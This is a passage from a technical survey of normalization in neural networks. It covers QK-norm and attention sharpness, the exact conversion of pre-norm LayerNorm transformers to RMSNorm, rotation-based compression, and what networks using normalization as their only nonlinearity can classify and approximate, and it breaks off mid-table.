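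Whether QK-norm makes every key selectable depends on the implementation. *SwiftQK* (2026) distinguishes a headwise form, which computes a divisor for each head, from a layerwise form, which computes one divisor for the keys of all heads. Several recent open model series use the layerwise form, which fixes only the combined length of a token's keys across heads. A token can therefore have a long key in one head and a short key in another, and the short key can fall inside the hull of that head's other keys. Many models also rotate each key after QK-norm by angles that depend on its position. Rotation preserves length, so with equal gains the keys stay on their sphere. With unequal gains, keys at different positions lie on differently rotated ellipsoids, and one key can fall inside the hull of the others.

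Fixing the length of keys also stops a model from using that length. Tao and colleagues, who propose a replacement for QK-norm, point out that a longer key makes a token's scores vary more from query to query. To test whether models use this, they swapped key lengths between text sequences, keeping positions and directions fixed. In a 190-million-parameter model with standard attention, the loss rose by 0.188. With QK-norm it rose by only 0.00012, as expected, since almost no variation in length remains to swap. The standard model therefore relied on key length, the same property that can make keys unselectable.

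The trade seems to matter little in large models. In Tao and colleagues' training runs, QK-norm reduced validation loss from 4.19 to 4.10 at 190 million parameters and from 3.54 to 3.52 at 370 million. It made no difference at 760 million or one billion, and at seven billion standard attention had a loss 0.01 lower. This fits the expectation that selectability matters mainly in small models, but the results would look the same if QK-norm simply made the small models' training more stable.

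### Ranking first by a small margin

A key must rank first to get most of the attention weight, but ranking first isn't enough. *Spatial Induction Heads* (2026) shows that if N other keys all score at least γ below the top key, together they receive at most Ne^(−γ) of the weight. To guarantee that their share stays below ε, the gap has to grow with the number of keys, and a gap of ln(N/ε) is large enough.

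When all keys have length r, a query q that points straight at one key scores it higher than a key at angle θ by ‖q‖ · r(1 − cos θ). Separating two keys that point in similar directions therefore takes a long query, but QK-norm fixes the query's length as well. With both vectors at length 1, scores lie between −1 and 1, so even a perfect match gets only 7 percent of the weight against 99 keys that point in the opposite direction. Henry and colleagues therefore multiplied the scores by a learned number, which started between 12 and 13 for the sentence lengths in their data.

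The RMSNorm version allows larger differences between scores. With 128 dimensions per head, gains of 1 and the usual division by √d_h, a perfect match scores √128 ≈ 11.3, while an unrelated key scores about zero. The match then gets 99 percent of the weight among a thousand unrelated keys, 45 percent among a hundred thousand and 8 percent among a million. *Spread Too Thin* (2026), which studies vision transformers at higher resolutions, gives the correction for added keys. If the other keys all score g below the top one and their number grows by a factor k, multiplying every score by 1 + (ln k)/g keeps the top key's weight unchanged. Going from a thousand keys to a hundred thousand requires a factor of 1.41.

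Learned gains can supply such a factor, but they are the same for every token. A query can still soften its attention by turning partly towards a direction in which the keys don't vary, much like the query that attends equally to all centred keys, but it can't attend more sharply than the gains allow. Tao and colleagues' conclusion that QK-norm suppresses each token's control over how sharply it attends is therefore too strong.

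Attention scores have a maximum even without QK-norm. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) proves that if scores are bounded, every attention weight shrinks in proportion to 1/n as the number of items n grows, and that this applies to any head attending over all tokens from a finite vocabulary. When a model normalizes only the input of the attention layer, its query and key matrices can still grow during training and raise the bound. QK-norm cancels that growth, so only its gains can raise the bound.

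If limiting query length hurt performance, normalizing only the keys should work better, since every key would be selectable and queries could be as long as necessary. Tao and colleagues tested this design, called QUEST, at 190 million parameters. Its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 116.1, compared with 111.8 for full QK-norm and 122.8 for standard attention. At seven billion parameters, they inserted relevant sentences into distracting text and measured how strongly attention favoured them. With one relevant sentence, QK-norm scored 0.238 and standard attention scored 0.272. With three, the scores were 0.415 and 0.418. If fixed lengths make attention less sharp in large models, the effect in these tests is small.

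## Turning a LayerNorm network into an RMSNorm network

Anyone who has the weights of a pre-norm transformer can move all of the centring in each LayerNorm into the surrounding weights, then replace LayerNorm with RMSNorm without retraining the model or changing its outputs. Jiang, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Pre-RMSNorm and Pre-CRMSNorm Transformers*, worked out this conversion to make transformers faster. Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, used it as the first step in compressing language models. In 2026, *Enjoy Your Layer Normalization with the Computational Efficiency of RMSNorm* extended it to other kinds of network, and Sun, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *GLF-Q*, applied it to vision transformers.

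### The conversion

Subtracting the mean from the residual stream of a pre-norm LayerNorm transformer at any depth changes nothing downstream, because every layer normalizes its input first and LayerNorm(x + c𝟏) = LayerNorm(x). The stream is the sum of the embedding and all the layer outputs so far, so its mean stays at zero if every term has mean zero. Each attention or feed-forward layer ends in a linear map W_out u + b_out, where u is whatever the layer has computed up to that point. Replacing W_out and b_out with PW_out and Pb_out, where P is the centring matrix from the first section, gives the layer's output mean zero.

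The conversion has four steps:

1. Replace every embedding e, including any position embedding, by Pe.
2. In every attention and feed-forward layer, replace W_out by PW_out and b_out by Pb_out. This subtracts from each column of the matrix, and from the bias, its own mean.
3. Fold each LayerNorm's gain and bias into W_in, the linear map that reads from it, as described earlier. The last LayerNorm's gain and bias go into the matrix that produces the next-token scores.
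4. Replace every LayerNorm by an RMSNorm with the same epsilon and no gain.

To see that the outputs agree, let x_l be a token's stream vector after l layers of the original network, and y_l the corresponding vector in the converted one. Step 1 gives y₀ = Px₀. Suppose that y_l = Px_l holds for every token after l layers. Then, leaving out the folded gain and bias,

RMSNorm(y_l) = RMSNorm(Px_l) = LayerNorm(x_l),

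so the next layer computes the same u in both networks. It follows that

y_{l+1} = Px_l + PW_out u + Pb_out = Px_{l+1}.

The relation therefore holds at every depth, and the final normalization produces the same vector in both networks. Epsilon doesn't change this, because LayerNorm's σ² is the mean square of Px.

Rounding errors can leave a small nonzero mean in the stream. Jiang and colleagues warn that these errors could accumulate in large models. But when they converted a trained vision transformer, ViT-H/14, its accuracy on the ImageNet validation images did not change.

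They also describe the reverse conversion. Once LayerNorm is restored, adding any multiple of 𝟏 to b_out or to any column of the converted W_out leaves the model's outputs unchanged. Every pre-norm LayerNorm model therefore belongs to a large family of models with different weights that compute the same function.

### One layer checked by hand

In this example, the stream is the vector (9, 1, 3, 3) from the first section, and the feed-forward layer has one hidden neuron. The LayerNorm has gain (2, 1, 1, 1) and bias (0, 1, 0, 0). The neuron sums the LayerNorm's outputs with weights (1, 2, 1, 0) and replaces a negative total with zero. The layer multiplies the neuron's value by (2, 0, 1, 1), adds the output bias (0, 0, 3, 1), and then adds the result to the stream.

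The output weights and the output bias each have mean 1, so the conversion turns them into (1, −1, 0, 0) and (−1, −1, 2, 0). Folding turns the input weights into (2, 2, 1, 0) and gives the neuron an offset of 2.

| | LayerNorm network | Converted network |
|---|---|---|
| Stream before the layer | (9, 1, 3, 3) | (5, −3, −1, −1) |
| After normalization, before any gain or bias | (1.67, −1, −0.33, −0.33) | (1.67, −1, −0.33, −0.33) |
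| Value of the neuron | 3 | 3 |
| Stream after the layer | (15, 1, 9, 7) | (7, −7, 1, −1) |
| After the next normalization | (1.4, −1.4, 0.2, −0.2) | (1.4, −1.4, 0.2, −0.2) |

The streams differ by their means, 4 before the layer and 8 after it, but both networks compute the same values from them. If we swapped in RMSNorm without centring the weights, it would normalize (9, 1, 3, 3) without subtracting the mean, and the neuron's value would be 6.6 instead of 3.

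### Where the recipe breaks

In a post-norm model, the normalized vector becomes the residual stream. If the LayerNorm has no gain or bias, the conversion still works because that vector already has mean zero. But a gain of (2, 1, 1, 1) turns the first normalized vector in the table into (3.33, −1, −0.33, −0.33), whose mean is 0.42. Folding the gain into the next linear layer doesn't help, because the residual connection also carries the vector past that layer. Jiang and colleagues conclude that a post-norm model with gains needs an explicit subtraction of the mean at this point. One extra linear step can therefore replace centring in such a model, but this doesn't establish that a standard RMSNorm model of the same size computes the same function. The second normalization in a peri-norm layer has the same problem, since its output also enters the stream with no linear layer in between.

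Ashkboos and colleagues describe their networks in pseudocode that normalizes after each residual addition. Read literally, the pseudocode describes post-norm networks, but their method of absorbing the gain is exact only if the residual connection bypasses the normalization, as it does in pre-norm networks. *QuaRot* (2024), which builds on their result, states the pre-norm assumption explicitly.

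The recipe also needs a linear layer to put P into. If a network applies LayerNorm directly to the output of a ReLU, the function that sets negative numbers to zero, no weights after the ReLU can do the centring, and centring before it would change which numbers are negative. Concatenation is a less obvious obstacle, because LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the whole joined vector, while separate linear layers would centre each part on its own mean. If (1, 3) and (5, 7) are joined, subtracting the joint mean gives (−3, −1, 1, 3), but centring each part separately gives (−1, 1, −1, 1).

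*Enjoy Your Layer Normalization with the Computational Efficiency of RMSNorm* turns these conditions into an algorithm. The algorithm traces the input of each LayerNorm back through additions and multiplications by constants. If every path ends at a linear layer, or at an operation whose output always has mean zero, RMSNorm can replace that LayerNorm. By this test, every LayerNorm in GPT-2, BERT, ViT, Phi, BLOOM and OPT can be replaced. The result for BERT needs qualifying because BERT is a post-norm model. The analysis leaves out gain and bias for simplicity, and for post-norm transformers in general the paper allows extra centring steps where no linear layer can do the centring.

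Dropout sets random coordinates to zero during training. If it acts on a layer's output before the addition to the residual stream, it makes the output's mean random instead of zero, which also breaks the equivalence. This affects only training, because models run without dropout afterwards.

### LayerNorm of width n equals RMSNorm of width n − 1

The coordinates of the converted stream always sum to zero, so one of its d dimensions is redundant. Jiang and colleagues drop the last coordinate, which equals minus the sum of the others. This requires a modified RMSNorm that accounts for the missing coordinate.

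A better choice of coordinates makes the modification unnecessary. *Parallel Layer Normalization for Universal Approximation* (Ni, Guo et al., 2025) proves this for networks made of a linear layer, a normalization and another linear layer, where both linear layers have biases. For n > 2, such networks with a LayerNorm of width n represent exactly the same functions as those with an RMSNorm of width n − 1.

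The proof is short. Choose n − 1 perpendicular unit vectors that span the hyperplane, and make them the columns of a matrix B. Then BᵀB is the identity and BBᵀ = P. The vector Bᵀh lists the coordinates of Ph within the hyperplane and has the same length as Ph. Without gain, bias or epsilon, this gives

LayerNorm(h) = √(n/(n−1)) · B · RMSNorm(Bᵀh),

RMSNorm(y) = √((n−1)/n) · Bᵀ · LayerNorm(By).

The square roots appear because LayerNorm's outputs have length √n and RMSNorm's have length √(n−1). In both lines, everything except the normalization is linear, so the layers before and after can absorb it. The result still holds with a fixed epsilon, since the first linear layer can also rescale its output to compensate. For n = 2, both sides reduce to the sign function, and the appendix includes this case by defining the normalization of a zero-length vector as zero.

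The equivalence carries over to the stream of a whole pre-norm transformer. After the model is converted, its stream can be rotated so that the hyperplane occupies the first d − 1 coordinates. The last coordinate is then always zero and can be deleted. The result is an RMSNorm transformer whose stream is one dimension narrower and whose computation is the same, apart from a constant factor in the weights and epsilon.

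Centring therefore doesn't let pre-norm transformers of a given width represent any new functions, and it slightly reduces what they can represent. With three neurons, for example, no linear layer can turn LayerNorm's circle of outputs into RMSNorm's sphere. At Llama-3-8B's width of 4,096, losing one dimension is unlikely to matter, but in a small network it can determine whether a construction fits in the available width.

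### Rotating an RMSNorm network

The deletion above relied on a symmetry that LayerNorm lacks. Let Q be an orthogonal matrix, which rotates or reflects vectors without changing their lengths. RMSNorm without a gain only divides by length, so

RMSNorm(Qx) = Q · RMSNorm(x).

Ashkboos and colleagues use this to rotate the entire stream. In column-vector form, their theorem replaces each embedding e with Qe, each W_in with W_in Qᵀ, and each W_out and b_out with QW_out and Qb_out. Each layer undoes the rotation when it reads from the stream and reapplies it when it writes back, so the network's outputs stay the same.

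*Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this fails for LayerNorm because centring singles out the all-ones direction. For example, LayerNorm sends (1, 1, 1, 1) to zero, but a rotation can turn that vector into (2, 0, 0, 0), which LayerNorm sends to (1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58). RMSNorm leaves both vectors unchanged. LayerNorm commutes only with rotations and reflections that map the all-ones line to itself.

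A learned gain breaks the symmetry of RMSNorm as well, because it scales each coordinate by its own factor. *QuaRot* points out that one must fold the gain into the neighbouring weights before rotating, which is usually easy in a pre-norm model.

Engineers use the symmetry to shrink models. Ashkboos and colleagues rotate the stream so that its coordinates follow the directions in which the data vary most, then delete the coordinates that vary least. They removed up to 25 percent of the parameters of Llama-2 70B and OPT 66B while keeping 99 percent of the original performance on standard tasks. OPT uses LayerNorm, so they had to convert it to RMSNorm first. Sun and colleagues also convert vision transformers to RMSNorm, then rotate them to spread unusually large activations over many coordinates before storing each number in three or four bits.

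### The all-ones direction in trained models

Zhang and Sennrich noted that RMSNorm's output changes when the mean of its input shifts, so a model with RMSNorm can carry information in the all-ones direction. For example, it could store a feature in the mean of a token's vector for later layers to use. The closest evidence on whether trained models do this comes from the angle measurements by Gupta, Ozdemir and Anumanchipalli.

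Those angles averaged 90.15° in Llama-3-8B, an RMSNorm model, and 101.5° in GPT-2 XL, a LayerNorm model. A vector at 101.5° has 4 percent of its squared length along 𝟏, compared with 0.06 percent if the squared length were spread equally over GPT-2 XL's 1,600 dimensions. In Llama-3-8B, the equal share is 0.024 percent, and even a vector at 90.45°, two standard deviations from the average, has only 0.006 percent along 𝟏.

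The conversion shows that GPT-2 XL does not use the all-ones direction, although at first sight it seems to use it heavily and Llama seems to avoid it. GPT-2 XL is a pre-norm LayerNorm model, so no layer can read the component along that direction, and centring the weights would delete that component without changing any output. The same applies to any other pre-norm LayerNorm model in the sample.

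The component may instead be a by-product of the optimizer. *Enjoy Your Layer Normalization with the Computational Efficiency of RMSNorm* gives the gradient for a weight matrix whose output LayerNorm will centre. Each column of that gradient sums to zero, so plain gradient descent would not change the column means of the weights. Adam, the usual optimizer for transformers, divides each entry of the gradient by an estimate of that entry's typical size. On the first step, it turns a gradient column of (2, −1, −1) into roughly (1, −1, −1), which no longer sums to zero. The means can then drift even though the loss doesn't depend on them. This might explain the 101.5°, but that hasn't been established.

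The rotation theorem makes Llama's angle a poor guide too, even though its layers can read the all-ones component. After folding in the gains, one could rotate Llama so that its most heavily used direction became 𝟏, which would change the angles drastically without changing the outputs. The small share along 𝟏 isn't clear evidence that Llama avoids that direction, either. When a few directions account for most of a stream's length, as they must for compression by deletion to work, most of the others hold less than an equal share.

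To find out whether an RMSNorm model uses the all-ones direction, one would have to delete that direction from its residual stream and compare the rise in loss with the rise from deleting other directions.

### Training with and without centring

Two networks that represent the same functions can still learn differently. Jiang and colleagues preserve LayerNorm's training behaviour by keeping the original matrix W_out as the learned parameter and using PW_out in the computation. The gradient then passes through P, and the stream stays centred. When they trained a small vision transformer on ImageNet and GPT-2 Small on Wikipedia text this way, the training curves closely matched those with LayerNorm. This confirms the equivalence but doesn't test ordinary RMSNorm, which has no P in front of the model's weights. Even if an ordinary RMSNorm model starts from converted weights, its updates will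 generally move the stream out of the hyperplane.

*Enjoy Your Layer Normalization with the Computational Efficiency of RMSNorm* compares LayerNorm, ordinary RMSNorm, and RMSNorm with centred weights. In a small translation experiment, ordinary RMSNorm lagged behind the other two after the first 100 epochs. It also did worse during training on a news classification task run with five random seeds. These results agree with the majority experiment, in which the model without centring learned more slowly.

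The paper's other comparisons are less favourable to centring. The table shows test losses for Swin-Tiny, a vision transformer, on 100 ImageNet classes, and for a 350-million-parameter language model after instruction fine-tuning.

| Test loss | LayerNorm | Ordinary RMSNorm | RMSNorm with centred weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification, mean of three seeds | 3.352 | 3.350 | 3.232 |
| Instruction fine-tuning | 0.2553 | 0.2526 | 0.2430 |

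LayerNorm and ordinary RMSNorm have almost the same results in both rows. RMSNorm with centred weights, in the third column, should behave exactly like LayerNorm except where dropout or a similar complication interferes. Yet in both experiments its results differ from LayerNorm's by far more than ordinary RMSNorm's do. Such complications, or chance, can evidently affect the results more than centring does.

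*The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* (Vompa and Tammet, 2026) compares LayerNorm and RMSNorm on logic problems. Each problem lists some facts and some rules of the form "if A and B, then C", and the model must decide whether a given statement follows. It either answers directly or writes out the derivation first. The models had eight layers and a width of 256, with or without feed-forward layers. They were trained on randomly generated problems and were also tested on problems from a different generator, which builds a hierarchy of rules and adds distractors.

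Vompa and Tammet also varied weight decay, which shrinks parameters slightly at every training step. Developers commonly exempt normalization parameters from weight decay. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the hierarchical problems, where guessing would get about 50% right.

| Model | LayerNorm, decay | RMSNorm, decay | LayerNorm, no decay | RMSNorm, no decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
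| Direct answer, with feed-forward layers | 79.9 | 92.5 | 49.0 | 51.5 |
| Direct answer, attention only | 88.0 | 87.6 | 51.5 | 50.1 |
| Written derivation, with feed-forward layers | 96.2 | 96.5 | 50.9 | 53.5 |
| Written derivation, attention only | 96.9 | 96.8 | 49.3 | 52.4 |

"Decay" and "no decay" refer only to the normalization parameters. With decay, LayerNorm and RMSNorm are within half a point of each other in three of the four rows. RMSNorm leads by 12.6 points in the other, but the comparison doesn't include the spread across random seeds. In another of the paper's experiments, eight-layer models varied by 2 to 7 points between seeds on hierarchical problems of a fixed depth. The hyperparameters also came from a grid search that selected RMSNorm, so they may suit it better.

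Removing the decay had a much larger effect. Every model fell to chance, even on the kind of problem it had trained on, where accuracy dropped from 97–100 percent to 49–55 percent. Centring made no difference to this.

Vompa and Tammet suggest that decay helps the gains suppress unneeded coordinates before attention. They report that many gains in their RMSNorm models lie near zero, but acknowledge that this is only a correlation. Decay can't help by giving the network access to new functions, since the next linear layer can absorb any gain. A simpler possibility is that training becomes unstable without decay. Their learning rate starts at 0.01, which is high for a transformer, and at that rate a decay setting of 0.1 shrinks each gain by 0.1 percent per step. Without this shrinkage, the gains could grow until the attention scores became too extreme for the network to train. Repeating the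 runs at a lower learning rate would help distinguish the two explanations.

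## Classifying and approximating with normalization as the only nonlinearity

Once centring is folded into the neighbouring weights, radial scaling is the only nonlinear step left in LayerNorm. To study how much a network can compute with that step alone, Ni and colleagues introduced the LN-Net in a 2024 paper. An LN-Net is a stack of linear layers, with biases, that has a LayerNorm between each layer and the next and no other activation function. Without the LayerNorms, the stack would reduce to one linear map plus a constant, so anything more it computes comes from normalization. Two later papers from the same group study what a wide but shallow network can compute with normalization, and whether normalization can also make a network unable to compute some functions.

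### XOR with one radial scaling

The exclusive-or (XOR) of two bits is 1 when they differ and 0 when they are equal. It is the textbook example of a problem that linear classifiers cannot solve. If the four possible inputs are the corners of a square, each class occupies one diagonal, so no straight line separates the two classes.

One radial scaling is enough to solve it. The first linear layer maps (x₁, x₂) to the vector ((x₁ − x₂)/√2, 0.5), and the scaling gives that vector length 1.

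| Input | XOR | After the linear layer | After scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | (0, 0.5) | (0, 1) |
| (1, 1) | 0 | (0, 0.5) | (0, 1) |
| (1, 0) | 1 | (0.707, 0.5) | (0.816, 0.577) |
| (0, 1) | 1 | (−0.707, 0.5) | (−0.816, 0.577) |

The second coordinate is now 1 for one class and 0.577 for the other, so a threshold at 0.8 separates them. RMSNorm would make the vectors √2 long instead of 1, which only moves the threshold.

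The linear layer computes t, the signed difference between the bits. Scaling the vector (t, 0.5) changes its second coordinate to 0.5/√(t² + 0.25), which is largest at t = 0 and depends only on the size of the difference, not its sign. The constant 0.5 is essential because without it the scaling would keep only the sign of t, which does not help compute XOR.

LayerNorm needs a third neuron because centring removes one dimension. With s = x₁ − x₂, the vector (1 + 3s, 1 − 3s, −2) sums to zero, so centring does not change it. LayerNorm's third output is −1.41 when the bits are equal and −0.71 when they differ.

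### Merging points until a threshold separates them

Ni and colleagues extend this trick to any number of points. Suppose that m distinct points each carry one of two labels. The first linear layer projects them onto a line, in a direction that keeps them all distinct. Each round of the construction then does the following:

1. Take the leftmost point p, and the nearest point q to its right that has the same label.
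2. Shift the line so that the midpoint between p and q is at zero, and give every point the second coordinate δ = (q − p)/2.
3. Scale every vector to length 1.
4. Keep only the second coordinate, and use it as the point's new position on the line.

A point at distance t from the midpoint of p and q moves to δ/√(t² + δ²), so two points merge only if they are mirror images about the midpoint, as p and q are. Points with different labels never merge. No point lies to the left of p, so no point to the right of q has a mirror image. The points between p and q all have the other label, so any two of them that merge have the same label.

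The table follows four points with alternating labels. The first round merges the A points at 0 and 2, and the second merges the two B points.

| Label | Starting position | After one scaling | After two scalings |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.71 | 0.99 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0.71 |
| A | 2 | 0.71 | 0.99 |
| B | 4 | 0.32 | 0.71 |

The rounds can stop as soon as one threshold separates the labels. Until then a suitable q always exists, because if no other point had p's label, a threshold just to the right of p would separate the labels. The paper's algorithm continues until each class is a single point, and read literally, it can fail by doing so. With A at −3 and B at −1, 1 and 3, it sets A aside and merges the B points at −1 and 1, which also merges A with the B point at 3. The theorem still holds, because a threshold at −2 already separated the classes before that round.

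Every round removes at least one distinct position, and any two positions are separable, so m − 2 rounds are enough. The linear maps at the end of one round and the start of the next combine into one layer, so each round uses one normalization, with two neurons for RMSNorm or three for LayerNorm.

With more than two labels, merging two points from the same class can also merge points from different classes. If the labels at 0, 1, 2 and 3 are A, B, C and A, merging the A points also merges B with C. This can happen only when two points have the same sum as two others, here 0 + 3 = 1 + 2. Ni and colleagues insert an extra scaling that removes all such equal sums, which brings the total to at most 2m LayerNorms.

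Ni and colleagues also state the two-label result as a bound on the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of points that a family of classifiers can label in every possible way. Since m points need at most m − 2 LayerNorms, an LN-Net with three neurons per layer and L LayerNorms has a VC dimension of at least L + 2. Each additional layer adds twelve parameters but raises the bound by only one. Ni and colleagues call their capacity results very loose.

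Epsilon does no harm here because, although it changes the new positions, mirror images still land on the same spot and other points stay apart. Rounding is a greater danger. A point a thousandth of δ from the midpoint ends up only half a millionth below a point exactly at the midpoint, so after many rounds a computer could merge points that would stay separate in exact arithmetic.

### Fitting random labels

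Ni and colleagues tested how much of this capacity training can reach by training LN-Nets on randomly labeled images from CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and MNIST (handwritten digits). Random labels have no pattern to learn, so training accuracy measures how much a network can memorize. The LN-Nets had 256 neurons per layer and various depths.

| Training accuracy with random labels (percent) | CIFAR-10 | MNIST |
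|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 18.51 | 15.38 |
| Best LN-Net | 55.85 | 19.44 |

Linear networks of several layers never beat the linear classifier, with or without residual connections. The LN-Nets generally improved with depth, though on MNIST the shallower ones didn't beat the linear classifier either. Their best results fell far short of the perfect fit that the theorem allows. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because its construction could need up to 100,000 layers to fit CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images.

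LayerNorm seems to have done more than make the networks easier to train. When Ni and colleagues replaced each LayerNorm with batch normalization, which also makes training easier, the network never outperformed the linear classifier on either dataset. This is mathematically expected, since batch normalization with stored statistics is a linear map plus a constant.

### Grouping the neurons

Grouped normalization splits a layer's neurons into groups and normalizes each group separately. Each group has its own divisor, so a layer with 32 groups has 32 nonlinear steps, compared with one in LayerNorm. Some networks with 256 neurons per layer, split into 32 groups of eight, fitted every random label on both datasets, and eight layers were enough.

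Ni and colleagues measure nonlinearity by summing the squared second derivatives of the outputs, which gives zero for a linear map. They prove that grouping never lowers this sum if each group has at least three neurons. With four neurons per group, the sum is at least d/8 times LayerNorm's, or at least 32 times for d = 256. They acknowledge that they chose this measure by intuition.

Accuracy dropped sharply with 128 groups of two. A LayerNorm of two neurons has only two possible outputs, apart from ties, so a small change in the weights almost never changes the output. The gradient is therefore zero nearly everywhere and doesn't show gradient descent how to change the weights. The second derivatives are zero too, so the proposed measure would classify this very nonlinear function as linear. Groups of two can represent many functions, as the step functions below show, but ordinary training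 can't find the weights needed.

To test on real labels, Ni and colleagues removed all the ReLUs from a ResNet, a convolutional image classifier with residual connections. This network keeps a vector of 128 channels at each position in the image. They compared five kinds of normalization on CIFAR-10.

| Normalization | Values that share a mean and a divisor | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
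| Instance | one channel, all positions | 10 | 10 |
| Batch | one channel, all positions, all images in the batch | 36.0 | 39.3 |
| LayerNorm | all channels, all positions | 59.5 | 62.85 |
| Group | some channels, all positions | 82.16 | 69.37 |
| Grouped at each position | some channels, one position | 99.66 | 86.66 |

A network with batch normalization and no activation is essentially a linear classifier at test time, so its 39.3 percent accuracy is a fair baseline for the others. LayerNorm raises accuracy to 62.9 percent, and grouping at each position raises it to 86.7 percent. The best version had 16 groups of eight channels. Ordinary ResNets with ReLU exceed 90 percent on this dataset, so grouped normalization recovers most of the accuracy that the missing activation would provide.

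The last row differs from LayerNorm both in normalizing each position separately and in splitting the channels into 16 groups. For a 32-by-32 grid of positions, LayerNorm in this form uses one divisor for the whole image, while the last row uses 16,384. A transformer's LayerNorm falls between the two because it normalizes each position separately but all channels together. The table has no row for that arrangement.

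Ni and colleagues attribute the failure of instance normalization to difficult training, but there may be a simpler reason. Instance normalization sets each channel's average over the image to a constant, and ResNets usually end by averaging each channel over the image. Without a ReLU in between, the classifier would receive the same numbers for every image and score exactly 10 percent on ten equally common classes.

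### What a single normalization cannot approximate

The merging construction relies on depth. With ordinary activations such as ReLU, width is enough, since a network with one sufficiently wide hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region. In *Parallel Layer Normalization for Universal Approximation*, Ni and colleagues prove that a network with one LayerNorm between two linear layers can't do this, however many neurons the LayerNorm spans. For inputs between −2 and 2, every such network differs from cos(πx) by at least 1 at some point.

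Their proof takes derivatives, but the reason is visible in a picture. As the input x varies, the first linear layer's output wx + b moves along a straight line. That line and the origin lie in a common plane, no matter how many neurons there are. Seen from the origin, a point that travels the whole length of the line turns through at most half a circle, so radial scaling sends the line to an arc of at most half a circle. The output layer reads off a position along some fixed direction. If θ is the angle along the arc, the result has the form

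f = r cos(θ − θ₀) + c,

and a cosine has at most one peak or trough within half a turn. The output can therefore change direction at most once as x increases. There is one exception, when the line passes through the origin. The output is then constant apart from a single jump.

The target has the values 1, −1, 1, −1 and 1 at the five integers from −2 to 2. A continuous function whose error is always less than 1 must alternate in sign at these points, so it must change direction at least three times, which no network of this kind can do. A function with one jump also fails, because it must take the same value at 1 and 2 or at −2 and −1, where the target's values differ by 2. The constant function 0 has an error of exactly 1, so no network of this kind does better than one that ignores its input.

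The same argument shows that the four alternating points in the merging example needed both scalings. A function that changes direction at most once can cross a threshold at most twice, but the labels A, B, A, B change three times. RMSNorm has the same restriction, because centring only replaces one straight line with another.

### Many small groups

Grouping removes the limit because each group has its own divisor and can contribute its own bend or jump to the sum that the output layer computes. Ni and colleagues prove that one layer of normalization, with enough groups of a fixed size, can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region.

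In the simplest construction, a group acts as the sign function. Given the pair (z, −z), LayerNorm's first output is sign(z), which is 1 for positive z and −1 for negative z. A sum of sign functions with different thresholds is a staircase. Suppose that the target is a function on the interval from 0 to 1 whose slope is never steeper than K. Cut the interval into N equal pieces, and on each piece let the staircase equal the target's value at the middle. No point is further than 1/(2N) from the middle of its piece, so the error is at most K/(2N). To keep it below ε, it is enough to use

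N = ⌊K/(2ε)⌋ + 1

groups, where the brackets mean rounding down. The cosine that defeated a single LayerNorm has a maximum slope of 4π when its domain shrinks to the interval from 0 to 1. An error below 0.1 then takes 63 groups, or 126 neurons in pairs.

Since gradient descent can't train sign functions, the second construction is more useful. Apply RMSNorm to the pair (z, 1). The mean of the squares is (z² + 1)/2, so

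RMSNorm(z, 1) = √2 · (z, 1)/√(z² + 1).

Dividing the first coordinate by √2 gives

φ(z) = z/√(z² + 1),

a smooth S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1, much like the common activation tanh. LayerNorm produces the same curve from groups of three neurons. One small group can thus stand in for one ordinary neuron with the activation φ, and any network of such neurons has an exact copy built from grouped normalization.

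Classical approximation theorems then carry over directly. Take a function of n variables, with n at least 2, on the ball of radius 1, and suppose that the function and all its derivatives up to order s are at most 1 in size. For every N, some network with N groups of at least three neurons has an error of at most

C · N^(−s/n),

where C depends only on n and s. Halving this bound requires 2^(n/s) times as many groups. For ten variables, that is 1,024 times as many if the theorem can use only first derivatives, but four times as many if it can use five orders. Ordinary networks with the activation φ have the same guarantee, so normalization neither avoids the cost of many variables nor makes it worse.

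Grouped LayerNorm networks can also approximate ReLU networks, but with a larger construction. For any ReLU network with L hidden layers of at most N neurons each, there is a grouped LayerNorm network with 2L normalizations, a width of 9N and groups of three that approximates it as closely as desired.

Epsilon makes normalization continuous, which rules out exact sign functions, but RMSNorm can still compute the curve φ. If the input is the pair (√(1 + 2ε)·z, 1), where ε is now the constant under the square root, the extra factor cancels and the output is the same as before. Every result that relies on φ therefore holds for normalization as engineers implement it.

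Networks with this design can also be trained to fit data. Ni and colleagues fitted functions made of eight sine waves using one hidden layer of 1,024 neurons, with grouped LayerNorm as the only activation. They standardized the targets, so always predicting the average would give a mean squared error of about 1. The error was 0.0048 with groups of four and 0.0079 with groups of eight. A small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 images with random labels fitted 24.6 percent of the training set when LayerNorm was applied over the whole image, and all of it when LayerNorm was applied to groups of four or eight channels at each position.

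### Can normalization take functions away?

Normalization also discards information, so adding it to a network that already has an activation might reduce what the network can represent. In *Activation-Adjacent Layer Normalization*, Ni and colleagues insert a normalization immediately before or after the activation in an ordinary network with one hidden layer of N neurons. They ask how many extra neurons the new network needs to approximate the original on a bounded set of inputs.

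In the most favourable cases, RMSNorm needs only one. Let h be the vector that is about to enter the normalization, and append a large constant M to it. The first N outputs of RMSNorm are then

√(N + 1) · h/√(‖h‖² + M²).

The next linear layer can multiply this by M/√(N + 1), which gives

h/√(1 + ‖h‖²/M²).

For large M, the divisor is close to 1 for every input, so the normalization has almost no effect. If h is never longer than 5 and M is 100, the result differs from h by at most about 0.12 percent. Geometrically, the constant moves the data far from the origin, so normalization places them on a small, nearly flat patch of the sphere.

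The constant lets us recover the length of h, which RMSNorm would otherwise erase, from the ratio of the other outputs to the constant's output.

LayerNorm needs a second extra neuron to cancel the effect of centring. When the normalization comes before the activation, the two new coordinates are M − s/2 and −M − s/2, where s is the sum of the coordinates of h. The whole vector then sums to zero, so centring leaves it unchanged. This doesn't work when the normalization comes directly after a ReLU, which never outputs a negative number. There, Ni and colleagues use the first extra neuron to make the output weights sum to zero, so that subtracting the mean doesn't affect the result, and the second to supply the large constant.

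How many extra neurons a network needs depends on the activation and on whether the normalization has a gain.

| Position of the normalization | Activation | Width with RMSNorm | Width with LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|---|
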